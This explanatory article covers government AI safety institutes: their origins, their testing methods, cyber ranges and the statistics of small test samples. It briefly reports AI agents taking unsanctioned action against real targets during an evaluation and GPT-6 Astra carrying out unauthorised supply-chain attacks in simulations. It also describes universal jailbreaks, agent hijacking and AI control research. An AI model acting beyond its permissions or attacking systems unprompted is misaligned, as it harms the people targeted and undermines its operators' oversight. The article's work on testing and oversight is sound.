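# AI safety institutes and how governments frame AI safety research

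## What is an AI safety institute, and why did governments create them?

An AI safety institute is a state-backed technical body that studies and tests advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and advises its government on the risks, usually without any power to regulate. The UK and the US announced the first two within a week of each other in autumn 2023, and about a dozen governments now have one or something similar. The institutes mostly test new AI models, ideally before release, to find out whether the models could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network, and whether the developers' safeguards work.

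A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. The Government Office for Science (2023), which advises UK ministers on science, used much the same definition. It noted that in October 2023 the term mainly covered foundation models, which are very large neural networks trained on huge amounts of data and adaptable to many tasks. Because the definition is relative, a model that counted as frontier in 2023 does not count now. The UK government, in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), conceded that people dispute the term. It also widened its institute's scope slightly to include narrow systems, which do a single job, if they have a high potential for harm.

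An *evaluation* is a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what its safeguards can stop it from doing. Testers might check whether a model gives expert-level help with chemistry, or whether a user can talk it out of refusing a dangerous request. The UK government said that an evaluation is not a pass/fail exam and that its institute would not certify any system as "safe".

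*Loss of control* means that AI systems act outside their operators' direction and the operators cannot readily stop or correct them. Evaluators check whether a system can do things that might lead to this, such as deceive operators, copy itself, or adapt when people try to intervene. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Rishi Sunak (2023) placed loss of control among the most unlikely but most extreme risks. He told the public not to lose sleep over it and acknowledged that some experts think it will never happen.

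### From a taskforce to an institute

The British institute grew out of a temporary team, the Foundation Model Taskforce, which the government announced in April 2023. In June the government appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as chair, reporting directly to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary. It said in *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* that it had modelled the team on the Covid-19 Vaccine Taskforce and backed it with an initial £100 million.

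At this stage the Taskforce was meant to help the country adopt AI as well as work on safety. On 7 September ministers renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce, telling the UK Parliament that the new name acknowledged its role in evaluating risks to public safety and global security.

Sunak announced the institute on 26 October, a week before he hosted the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. It formally replaced the Taskforce on 2 November, the summit's last day, and made the testing of AI permanent. The government also separated this testing from the promotion of AI. The safety researchers moved to the institute, while the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology kept the work of finding public-sector uses for AI and strengthening British AI capabilities.

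The US had announced its own institute the day before, on 1 November, while Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was at Bletchley Park, as Asharq Al-Awsat reported in *US to Launch its Own AI Safety Institute* (2023). The U.S. Department of Commerce, in *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023), placed the institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. The institute would support duties that President Biden had assigned to the department in an executive order earlier that week.

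*Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, which the UK government published on 2 November, listed a partnership with the US institute, announced only the day before. Raimondo did not name the US institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, until February 2024. A year after the executive order, the U.S. Department of Commerce reported that it had staffed the institute and set up its consortium of about 280 members.

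Japan set up an institute in February 2024. The larger expansion followed the second summit, held in Seoul in May 2024, where ten countries and the European Union agreed to build an international network of institutes. Singapore designated an existing research centre as its institute that month. Canada and South Korea opened theirs in November 2024, India and France announced theirs at the end of January 2025, and Australia followed in November 2025.

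### The reasons governments gave

British ministers argued for an AI safety institute partly on the grounds that the government lacked expertise. In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) wrote that in June 2023 a department of roughly 1,500 civil servants employed one frontier AI researcher, who had three years of experience in the field and had paused his PhD to take the job. The people who understood the most advanced models worked for the companies that built them, or for a handful of universities and non-profits.

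The Taskforce tracked its progress in years of combined research experience. It started with three and claimed over 50 by early September, and Hogarth (2023) put the figure at 150 by the end of October. This measure is crude, since 50 years could mean five veterans or twenty-five recent graduates, but a total of three still shows how little research experience the Taskforce had at the start.

Officials also had no way to check what companies told them. Developers tested the safety of their own models, but to no common standard, and the UK government wrote that no one outside the companies could verify the results. Sunak said the developers were "marking their own homework" while competing to build the best models fastest.

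This argument alone supports independent testing, which a university or a private auditor could do. The argument for a government tester rests more on secrecy. To judge whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon or attack a power grid, the tester needs to know a good deal about how such things are done, and states do not share that knowledge with auditors. This is why the government claims that only governments can run evaluations on national security questions. The secrecy argument is much weaker for social harms such as bias, which the institute also planned to test for.

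The third reason was that ministers thought it too early to legislate. Sunak asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand, and said that the UK would not rush to regulate. Three months later, the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024) explained this position in more detail. Existing regulators would apply general principles in their own sectors. The paper said that every country would eventually need some mandatory measures, but that acting before the risks were clear could lose the benefits of the technology and leave the law unable to adapt. The institute's technical experts would help the government gain the understanding it lacked.

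On the day of Sunak's speech, Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute called the claim of ignorance "overly bleak" in the University of Oxford's *Expert Comment* (2023). He noted that researchers had spent years explaining how AI works and mapping its social and ethical risks. He seems right about harms that people had already studied. The case for waiting is stronger for abilities that no model had yet shown, because legislators would have been guessing. Sunak did not make this distinction, and used uncertainty about future systems as a reason to hold back on regulating AI in general.

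The UK government also had a commercial motive. Sunak said that making the country a leader in safe AI would attract jobs and investment, and the government expected safer systems to speed up adoption.

The US government put less emphasis on the lack of knowledge about AI in arguing for its institute. The Commerce Department presented the institute as an extension of NIST's existing work, and Raimondo cited NIST's long history of developing standards.

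### What the institutes do

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024), a study for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, compares a "first wave" of British, American and Japanese institutes. All three were technical government bodies with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. The study predates several institutes and most of the name changes, but the three functions it lists, research, standards and cooperation, are still a useful introduction to the subject. Evaluation is part of all three.

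The three institutes' research was mostly developing and running tests, but they were at very different stages. Only the UK had published substantial evaluation work. It had also publicly released its testing software, Inspect, and was exploring the "safety case", a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. The US had detailed plans. Japan had said it would not do research and development itself and planned to use tests built by other institutes.

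In this context, standards are mainly voluntary guidance for companies. The US institute drafted advice on managing the misuse of powerful models, including how to set risk thresholds and prevent model theft. Japan mapped its business guidelines onto NIST's existing framework for managing AI risk so that companies using one could understand the other. In the UK, a separate body, the AI Standards Hub, handled formal standard-setting.

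Cooperation covers exchanges between governments, companies and researchers. At Bletchley, for example, governments commissioned an international scientific report on advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of machine learning, chaired it, and the UK institute provided the secretariat.

The three-part list simplifies somewhat. The UK government's founding list included evaluations, foundational safety research and information exchange, but had no separate entry for standards. The Commerce Department began with standards, as one might expect of an institute inside NIST, and added test environments where outside researchers could examine models.

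### What an institute is not

Unlike regulators, most AI safety institutes cannot order a company to do something. The UK government said from the start that its institute would not decide regulation or be responsible for whether a developer released a model. If the institute's testers find something alarming, they can tell the company and ministers, but the company still decides whether to launch.

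Araujo and colleagues thought that this had helped the early institutes by letting them stay small and specialised and avoid some political fights. They also acknowledged that an agency with both expertise and legal powers might write technically sounder rules. The EU's AI Office comes closest to this. It evaluates advanced models and deals with the other institutes as a counterpart, but it also enforces the EU's AI Act.

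A company's safety team has more direct control over the model than any institute. It can work on the model during training, add safeguards and argue internally for a delay. But it has a conflict of interest, because its employer makes money from the release. An institute's staff do not have that conflict, but they depend on the developer for access and cannot change the model themselves. The developer is still responsible for the safety of what it sells, even after outside testing.

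Non-profit evaluators are harder to tell apart from institutes, because they use similar methods and started using them earlier. Before the Taskforce existed, ARC Evals, now called METR, had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to test whether their unreleased models could copy themselves and adapt without human help. The Taskforce then made it a partner. Paul Christiano, who co-founded the Alignment Research Center (the "ARC" in ARC Evals), sat on the Taskforce's advisory board and later joined the leadership of the US institute.

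State backing sets an AI safety institute apart. A government can give testers access to secret information and send them to negotiate with other governments. Araujo and colleagues suspected that state backing also helps institutes get access to models, since a company that refuses a government's request may expect a law compelling it to comply later. State backing also matters to the definition of an institute. Some analysts count a Chinese AI Safety Network as one, but Araujo and colleagues found relatively little government involvement in it.

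### Names and dates

Several of these bodies have changed their names, and older documents use the older ones.

- **UK institute:** Foundation Model Taskforce (April 2023), Frontier AI Taskforce (7 September 2023), AI Safety Institute (2 November 2023), AI Security Institute (February 2025). The abbreviation AISI covers the last two.
- **US centre:** US AI Safety Institute (November 2023), Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (June 2025), Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI (October 2026).
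- **The Network:** International Network of AI Safety Institutes (agreed in May 2024, launched in November 2024), International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (December 2025).

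## How does an institute's work differ from safety mechanisms inside AI systems?

A *technical safety mechanism* is anything a developer builds into or around an AI system to change what the system does or can do. Institutes mostly produce information, which makes an AI system safer only if somebody acts on it.

### The main technical mechanisms

A developer can intervene earliest in the training data. Filtering out papers on making pathogens more dangerous, for example, leaves the model with less of that knowledge to pass on. In October 2026 UK AISI published a test of this safeguard on open-weight protein models, which anyone can download and run. It found that the filtering was effective and selective but might not withstand fine-tuning, the extra training a user can do after downloading a model.

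A developer can also train the model to refuse some requests. In its safety report on GPT-5.5, a 2026 model, OpenAI says it trained the model to turn down requests that clearly enable harm, such as deploying malware or stealing passwords.

Classifiers are separate programs that check what users type and what the model writes. OpenAI uses two in sequence to guard against cyber misuse of GPT-5.5. A fast one checks whether the content concerns cybersecurity. If it does, a second model classifies the kind of threat in the response, if any, and blocks the response if the risk is high.

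Monitoring covers an account's behaviour over time as well as single messages. When an account crosses a risk threshold, OpenAI may review it, sometimes with human staff, and then restrict or ban the user. Newer monitoring also covers the model's own activity. For GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, OpenAI described monitoring that can stop activity the model may not have permission for.

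Access limits control who can use which abilities. For example, OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber program gives network defenders more help from the model once the company has verified their identities.

Developers usually combine these mechanisms because each one sometimes fails. OpenAI wrote of GPT-5.6 that severe harm requires a series of successful steps, and that it had placed barriers throughout the series. The barriers also hinder legitimate users. In the GPT-5.5 report, OpenAI conceded that acting against whole accounts is a coarse tool and that its monitors may flag valuable defensive work.

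### What an institute produces

An institute produces measurements, guidance for developers, advice to ministers and, in some countries, research grants. The table compares these outputs with the safety mechanisms inside AI systems.

| | Who acts | What changes | How it takes effect | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Developer, before training | What the model knows | The model has less dangerous knowledge to give | A user trains the knowledge back in, or the model loses useful knowledge |
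| Refusal training | Developer, during training | How the model responds | The model declines a request | The model answers a harmful request or refuses a harmless one |
| Classifiers | Company running the model | What gets through to the user | Software blocks a message | Harmful text gets through, or legitimate work stops |
| Monitoring | Company running the model | Who can go on using it | The company restricts or bans an account | Nobody notices misuse until the harm is done |
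| Access limits | Company running the model | Who can use which abilities | The company checks users before granting access | The wrong person gets in, or a defender cannot |
| Measurements | Institute | What developers and officials know | Somebody acts on the result | The test misses a danger, or nobody acts |
| Guidance | Institute | What counts as good practice | Developers adopt it | Developers ignore it, or it goes out of date |
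| Advice | Institute | What ministers know | Ministers legislate, negotiate or spend | Ministers ignore it, or the advice is wrong |
| Grants | Institute and other funders | Which research gets done | A developer adopts the resulting method | The research yields nothing, or no developer uses it |

An institute can do its job well without changing any AI system, if developers decide that fixing the flaws it finds would cost too much. This makes institutes harder to judge than filters. A developer can count how many harmful requests its filter missed, but crediting an institute with an improvement requires knowing what the developer would have done without it.

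### From a finding to a fix

An institute tests a model or a safeguard and reports the result privately to the developer, because publishing a working attack would help attackers. The developer decides whether to change a safeguard in response. If it does, the institute tests again to see whether the change worked.

The best-documented examples date from 2025. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the UK institute began testing the company's safeguards against biological misuse in May of that year and continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The teams met about once a week. The institute produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and OpenAI responded by re-engineering parts of the product, correcting how it enforced its policies, and training some classifiers further. The institute then tested the safeguards again.

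OpenAI gave the UK testers things that no outside attacker would have, including unreleased prototypes of its safeguards and versions of its models without some of the usual guardrails. It also switched off the system that would have banned their accounts. This made the testing more efficient, but some of the flaws would have been much harder for a real attacker to find.

The US centre, then called CAISI, found two security vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. In some circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have used them to take control of the computer systems that the agent could reach during a session. CAISI reported them immediately, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. CAISI had seen the product early, but it found the vulnerabilities by testing the released version, which customers were already using.

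Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes much the same process. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave both bodies several early versions of its classifiers. It patched some of the weaknesses they found, but in one case it decided a patch would not be enough and restructured the safeguard to address the whole class of weakness. An outside tester is probably most useful when its findings lead to this kind of redesign, since a developer that only patches the reported flaw may leave similar flaws in place.

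These accounts show that the path can work, but not how often. The two companies chose what to publish, and neither listed a finding it had decided not to act on. The institutes have added little information. NIST, the US centre's parent agency, said its work had led to concrete security improvements and referred readers to the companies' posts for details.

An institute also cannot always confirm by retesting that a developer's fix works. UK AISI tested GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards before launch and found a *universal jailbreak*, a single method that defeats the safeguards across a wide range of requests. Experts took six hours to develop it. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the version it supplied had a configuration problem, so the institute could not verify that the final set-up worked. OpenAI reported that the launch version blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak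 from its other external testing campaigns. That is reassuring about those jailbreaks, but it does not confirm that the launch version blocked the one UK AISI found.

### Goodwill, law and publicity

An institute depends on the developer's goodwill first to get access and again when the developer decides what to do about the institute's report. When the US institute signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, NIST said it planned to give the companies feedback on "potential safety improvements". Anthropic lists outside testing by the British and American bodies among its voluntary commitments.

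A developer can withdraw this kind of access, or never offer it. In September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to selected US organisations without giving the UK institute the model first. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* pointed out that the institute could still find problems later, but too late for Anthropic to change the safeguards before launch.

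A law could replace developers' voluntary cooperation, but it would need to cover more than testing. OpenAI has argued that the US federal government should lead testing of the most advanced systems, and that this work should strengthen the US centre. A legal duty to submit a model for testing would not oblige the developer to fix anything unless the law also specified what happens after a bad result and who decides whether a result is bad enough to require action.

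Without a law, an institute can put pressure on a developer by publishing its findings. In September 2026 UK AISI reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models. A public finding like this gives customers, journalists and ministers a reason to ask the developer what it intends to do. Publicity works less well for flaws in safeguards, because the institute has to leave out the details that would prove the flaw exists. An institute may also be reluctant to embarrass a developer if it will want access to that developer's next model in a few months.

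### A worked example: DualChem

In October 2026 Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, published a chemistry benchmark called DualChem with the US centre, which had just become CAISSI. A benchmark is a standard set of questions that lets testers compare the scores of many models. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, DualChem was the first benchmark from a research agreement the two announced in February 2025. The government chose chemistry as the subject.

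DualChem has 600 questions on topics such as designing and synthesising molecules. Experts compiled them, and reviewers with PhD-level knowledge checked them. Earlier benchmarks focused on openly harmful requests, whereas these are realistic questions with an ambiguous *dual use*, meaning the same answer could serve a good or a bad purpose. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, gave the example of how to synthesise a protein, where the process is much the same whether the result is useful or dangerous.

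Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the benchmark. They generally got about 50% of the answers right, and the best got about 67%. Models often disagreed with the experts about how serious a question's dual use was. Even when a model identified a question as potentially dual-use, it usually still answered.

The accuracy figures measure ability, so a higher score is better for chemists but possibly worse for public safety. They do not measure *uplift*, which is how much better a person performs a task with a model than with the other means they have. Sehwag said the team wanted to study how much a novice could gain from a model. Measuring that would require comparing novices who have the model with novices who have only textbooks and a search engine.

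A model is not necessarily wrong to answer a dual-use question, because most people who ask how to make a protein have good reasons. The more worrying result is that models did not refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, although Sehwag's team expected them to.

DualChem did not change any of the 30 models. Before the benchmark could make a model safer, somebody would have to decide which of these questions a model should refuse, and for whom. The accuracy score and refusal rate don't determine that. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that the government has to analyse the results and make the policy decisions.

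A developer would then have to accept that its model falls short and choose a remedy. It could retrain the model to weigh risk against benefit, add a classifier for the most dangerous areas of chemistry, or restrict some kinds of help to verified chemists. Because Scale has withheld the questions to prevent developers from training their models on them, the developer would need a description of the weakness and examples of its own to work from. Finally, someone would have to rerun the test and check that the new version still helps ordinary chemists, since a model that refused all 600 questions would look very safe but be useless in a laboratory.

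The government could also use the results without asking for changes to a model, for instance by setting conditions on what its own departments buy. Scale would like the government to commission more benchmarks of this kind. It has a commercial interest in the idea, which may still be a good one.

Benchmark scores can also inform a decision to release a model. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) tested a coding model on WMDP, an older multiple-choice test of dual-use knowledge. The model scored 64.6% on the chemistry questions, while three comparable models that anyone can download scored between 65.9% and 76.5%. On biology it scored 78.1%, and the others scored 83.2% or more. A developer can cite figures like these to argue that releasing its model would add little danger. The argument is reasonable for one release, but it gets weaker if every developer uses it in turn, because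 each new model can raise the level that the next developer compares its model against.

Benchmarks also become less useful over time. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many tasks in biology benchmarks are no longer informative, and that recent gains are concentrated in the difficult tasks. The top score on DualChem is 67%, so it can still distinguish between models, but anyone who wants to use it for decisions will need to keep adding harder questions.

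### Is safety a property of the model?

Sehwag's protein example also illustrates a broader objection to looking for safety inside the model. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that, with a few exceptions, whether a model is safe depends on where and how people use it.

Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal's message tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. A model can write a persuasive email telling the recipient to click a link before a deadline. Nothing in that text is malicious, because the harm is in the page behind the link, which the model never sees. "Phishing emails are just regular emails", they wrote. A developer could only be sure that its model never wrote a phishing email by stopping it from writing emails at all.

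They applied the same reasoning to biological weapons. On their account, the hard parts are getting materials, growing the pathogen without killing it or infecting oneself, and spreading it. Most questions a terrorist would ask concern general biology, so to rule out helping, the model would have to refuse to assist with any bioengineering. The underlying problem is that the user decides how much to tell the model about the purpose, and a malicious user will leave out the incriminating part.

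Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the main defences against misuse should sit outside the model, where attackers use its output. For phishing, these defences are email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses, which work just as well on emails that humans write. They also wanted people to judge a model's release by its *marginal risk*, the risk it adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already make possible.

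They did not claim that training models to refuse is useless. Their essay is mainly about misuse, and they thought the argument applied less strongly to many other failures. They also made exceptions for content that is harmful however it is used, such as AI-generated sexual images of children.

Cullen (2024) replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures belong in the model, while others belong in the system around it or the setting where people use it. Deciding where each measure belongs takes skill, and he considers blanket statements that exclude either kind unhelpful.

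This correction matters a good deal for open-weight models. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can no longer monitor them, block their messages or close their accounts, so any lasting safeguard has to be in the model itself. If filtering the training data removes knowledge that has few innocent uses, the model cannot supply that knowledge, however well the user hides the purpose. UK AISI's result for protein models supports this up to a point, since the filtering worked but might not survive further training. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that this is why other defences have to be ready.

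The objection is also weaker when a model acts on its own. In UK AISI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra attacked targets without anyone asking it to. No user was hiding a criminal purpose from it, so missing context about a user's intentions does not explain the attacks. A developer has good reason to look for the fault in the model's training, as well as in the permissions and monitoring around it.

Narayanan and Kapoor seem right about requests that look the same whether or not the user is honest, including much of DualChem. Developers have partly adopted this view in practice. OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.5 use account reviews and identity checks to get information about the user that the text of a request does not contain.

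The essay also makes a good case for institutes or something like them. Narayanan and Kapoor wanted *red teaming*, in which testers act as attackers, to give early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do. They thought outsiders should lead it, because a developer has little reason to build the best possible attack and then admit that it can't prevent that attack. They were also wary of some outsiders, noting that until recently much of the evidence on biological risks from language models had come from groups that relied on a small number of effective altruism organisations, part of a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk.

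If the best defence is outside the model, others besides the developer need to know what the institute has found. Email providers and network operators can act on a warning even if the developer changes nothing. The UK institute has done some work of this kind, for example with the National Cyber Security Centre on how defenders can use advanced AI to stay ahead of attackers.

### When institutes build safeguards themselves

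Institutes measure safeguards and developers build them, but the two roles overlap. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* says the institute works with developers to help governments understand the risks and to help companies strengthen their safeguards. When its staff test a prototype, suggest what is wrong and test the next version a week later, they take part in the design. This probably produces better safeguards than a single test before launch. It also gives the institute a stake in the result, since a poor assessment of the finished product would partly reflect on its own advice.

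The UK institute also does research on safeguards that is not tied to one company's product. In March 2025 UK AISI set out an approach to technical solutions for misuse and loss of control. That October it released ControlArena, a software library for experiments in *AI control*, which tries to limit the harm a model could do even if it works against its operators. It has also studied how to reduce sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear, and it funds outside research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. In October 2026 it published its view of the technical practices that frontier developers most urgently need. This work affects the AI systems the public uses only if developers adopt it.

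The clearest case of government expertise going into a working safeguard is Anthropic's classifier for nuclear misuse. Anthropic developed it with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, rather than with an AI safety institute. Even in this case, the company operates the classifier, which it runs on real Claude conversations, and could turn it off. Anthropic says early data suggest the classifier works well, and it planned to share the approach with other developers through an industry body.

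The UK institute does control one AI system, its own testing set-up. In 2026 it disclosed that AI agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The institute had to change the safeguards itself, and on 1 October it described the security changes it had made to its evaluations and the work that remained.

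## How does an institute test a model, and what can the result show?

An institute's test starts from a *threat model*, an account of who might do harm with an AI system and what steps they would have to take. The testers design tasks that represent those steps, get access to the AI model, try to bring out its full ability, and run each task several times. They then grade the attempts, compare them with what people can do, and write up the result. A choice at any of these stages can raise or lower the score. UK AISI's cyber tests are a good example because the institute has published their designs along with the scores.

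### From a threat to a task

UK AISI began testing models' hacking ability in 2023 by probing them in chat. It moved on to *capture-the-flag* challenges, in which a model must exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden string of characters, called the flag. These are easy to grade, because the model either produces the flag or doesn't.

Ghanem (2025) explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that the public challenges the institute had adapted were unrealistic, fairly simple, and poor at representing the monitoring an attacker would have to get past. The institute therefore used its threat models to design its own *cyber ranges*, simulated networks where a model must chain many steps across several machines.

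The institute still uses short challenges. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, it has 95 narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty, covering skills such as cryptography and reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). Success on one of these tasks shows that a model has a particular skill, while success on a cyber range shows that it can combine skills over a long operation.

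The cyber range with the longest published record is "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes it as 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over completely. The institute estimates that a human would need 20 hours to finish the attack.

Other threats require different tasks, and measuring uplift in biology requires novices. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported that non-experts were almost five times more likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus from scratch when they used models than when they used only the internet. The institute also ran tests in a real laboratory, which is a useful check because a protocol that seems feasible in writing can still fail when someone tries it.

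A test of persuasion measures a change in people. AISI used large-scale experiments to study what makes conversational AI persuasive, and *Science* published the results in December 2025.

An institute can test a model's safeguards by measuring how long its own experts take to break them. According to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a release from the UK's science and technology department (DSIT), the time needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, an improvement of about 40 times. The testers still got past every system's safeguards.

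### Access and elicitation

Testing the public version of a model would often reveal more about its filters than about the model itself. If a classifier blocks an attack halfway through, testers can't tell whether the model could have finished it. Developers therefore let UK AISI switch off their cyber classifiers. The resulting score applies to a version of the model that ordinary customers can't use, which is reasonable if the aim is to learn what would happen should the safeguards fail.

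*Elicitation* is a tester's effort to bring out a model's full ability through prompts, tools and computing budget. Testers usually count the budget in tokens, the words and fragments of words that a model reads and writes. They also connect the model to a *scaffold*, software that lets it run commands and keep working on a long task.

The number of tokens a model can use in a test greatly affects its result. UK AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at The Last Ones, and Claude Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached the limit. The institute expected it to do better with more tokens. In 2025 the institute published a protocol for elicitation experiments to help testers decide more systematically how much effort to put into drawing out a model's abilities.

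A test's result also depends on how persistent the testers are. When the US centre, then called CAISI, found two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent in 2025, it first thought that attackers could not use them. OpenAI wrote that, after further analysis, the team combined them with *agent hijacking*, in which an attacker plants instructions that an AI agent reads and follows. The full attack worked about half the time.

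### Inspect and private questions

Running all this by hand would be slow, and two teams would rarely do it the same way. In spring 2024 AISI released Inspect, its software for building and running evaluations, as open source, so anyone can use and modify the code. Inspect handles the prompts, lets a model use tools, runs multi-turn conversations, and can have a second model grade the answers.

The institute has since built other tools around Inspect. Inspect Evals is a collection of dozens of ready-made tests. A sandboxing toolkit helps testers run agents in isolated computing environments, and Inspect Scout helps them search *transcripts*, the records of everything a model wrote and did during a run. Because the software is public, another institute or a developer can repeat a test under much the same conditions. This matters because two groups that use different tools can get different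 scores from the same model even if neither has made a mistake.

The most sensitive tasks have to stay private. If developers train a model on text that contains the questions and answers, a high score may reflect memory. Testers avoid this by using *held-out* data, which are questions they have not made public. Data Phoenix's *AISI finds leading LLMs are still vulnerable to jailbreaking* reported that UK AISI used more than 600 private questions in biology and chemistry in its first published tests, in 2024. The US standards agency has taken the same approach with a service that will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas, according to Kelley (2026) in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*.

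Private questions have become more important now that models can browse the internet, since a model that can't solve a task may look up somebody else's solution. But outsiders can't examine private questions, so readers have to trust the institute to notice any that are ambiguous or paired with a wrong answer.

### Grading and comparison with people

Testers can easily check whether a model found the flag in a hacking challenge, and on a cyber range they can also count the steps it completed. Written answers are harder to grade because they require judgment. Human experts are slow and expensive, while grading models are quick but make mistakes of their own. In 2025, UK AISI published a statistical framework for checking how reliable these automatic graders are.

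Testers also repeat each task, because a model may succeed once and fail the next time. In spring 2026 the institute typically gave leading models five runs at each narrow task and ten at each range. It has since released a tool, optstop, that continues testing only where the results are still uncertain.

A model's success rate is easier to interpret alongside a human one. In the 2024 tests, three of the five models did about as well as human experts who had web search and up to an hour to answer the questions. For cyber tasks, the institute compares models with people by how long the tasks take human experts. It timed experts on over a third of its narrow tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. The comparison is weakest for the six longest tasks, where the models' results are now most impressive, because those tasks have only a few timings.

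### How much can ten attempts show?

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of Mythos Preview had completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts.

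The two results alone don't establish that the success rate rose over the month, let alone doubled. Suppose that each attempt is independent and has the same chance of success. The model's true rate is the share of attempts it would complete over a very large number of them, and ten attempts give only a rough estimate of that rate.

The *Wilson interval* expresses how rough. It gives a range of plausible true rates and works better for small samples than the simple margin of error used in many opinion polls. If *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of attempts and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence, the ends of the interval are:

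(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

If a model succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts, the 95% Wilson confidence interval for its true success rate is about 11% to 60%. For 6 of 10, it is about 31% to 83%. A true rate of 45% is well within both ranges.

Two intervals can overlap even when there is a real difference, so comparing the results directly is better. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a gap at least this large, in either direction, if the two versions were equally good. Here that probability is about 37%. An 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 30% to 60% would require about 42 attempts with each version.

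The newer checkpoint was probably better, based on several pieces of evidence together. One is that it also completed the institute's second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. The size of the improvement is still very uncertain.

Small samples are more informative when the results are lopsided. In December 2026 the institute published results from a harder range, Zero Energy. Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 of its runs that ran to the end. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, never solved it.

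| Range and date of report | Model | Completed | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| The Last Ones, May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |
| The Last Ones, May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Cooling Tower, May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Zero Energy, December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 74–100% |
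| Zero Energy, December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 76–100% |

Similar caution applies to the narrow tasks. In April the institute reported a 73% success rate for Mythos Preview on expert-level tasks. The institute later compared the model with GPT-5.5, and Digital Watch reported the results as 71.4% for GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview. The 2.8-point difference between the models is smaller than the 4.4-point difference between the two Mythos Preview results, so it would be unwise to conclude from this evidence that either model is better at hacking.

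These intervals reflect only random variation between runs. They would be just as narrow if the range were a poor imitation of a real network.

### How fast is the ability growing?

UK AISI also combines results from its narrow tasks to estimate a model's *time horizon*, the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. For example, the institute estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, provided they resemble the tasks in the suite. It then fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models at each date and calculates how long the horizon takes to double.

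In November 2025 the institute estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, or growing about 2.8 times a year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or nearly six times a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were then well above both trends. AISI said it could not tell whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

The February estimate doesn't depend on any single model, since it stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one is left out. METR, a non-profit evaluator, uses a similar method for software engineering, and the institute calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results.

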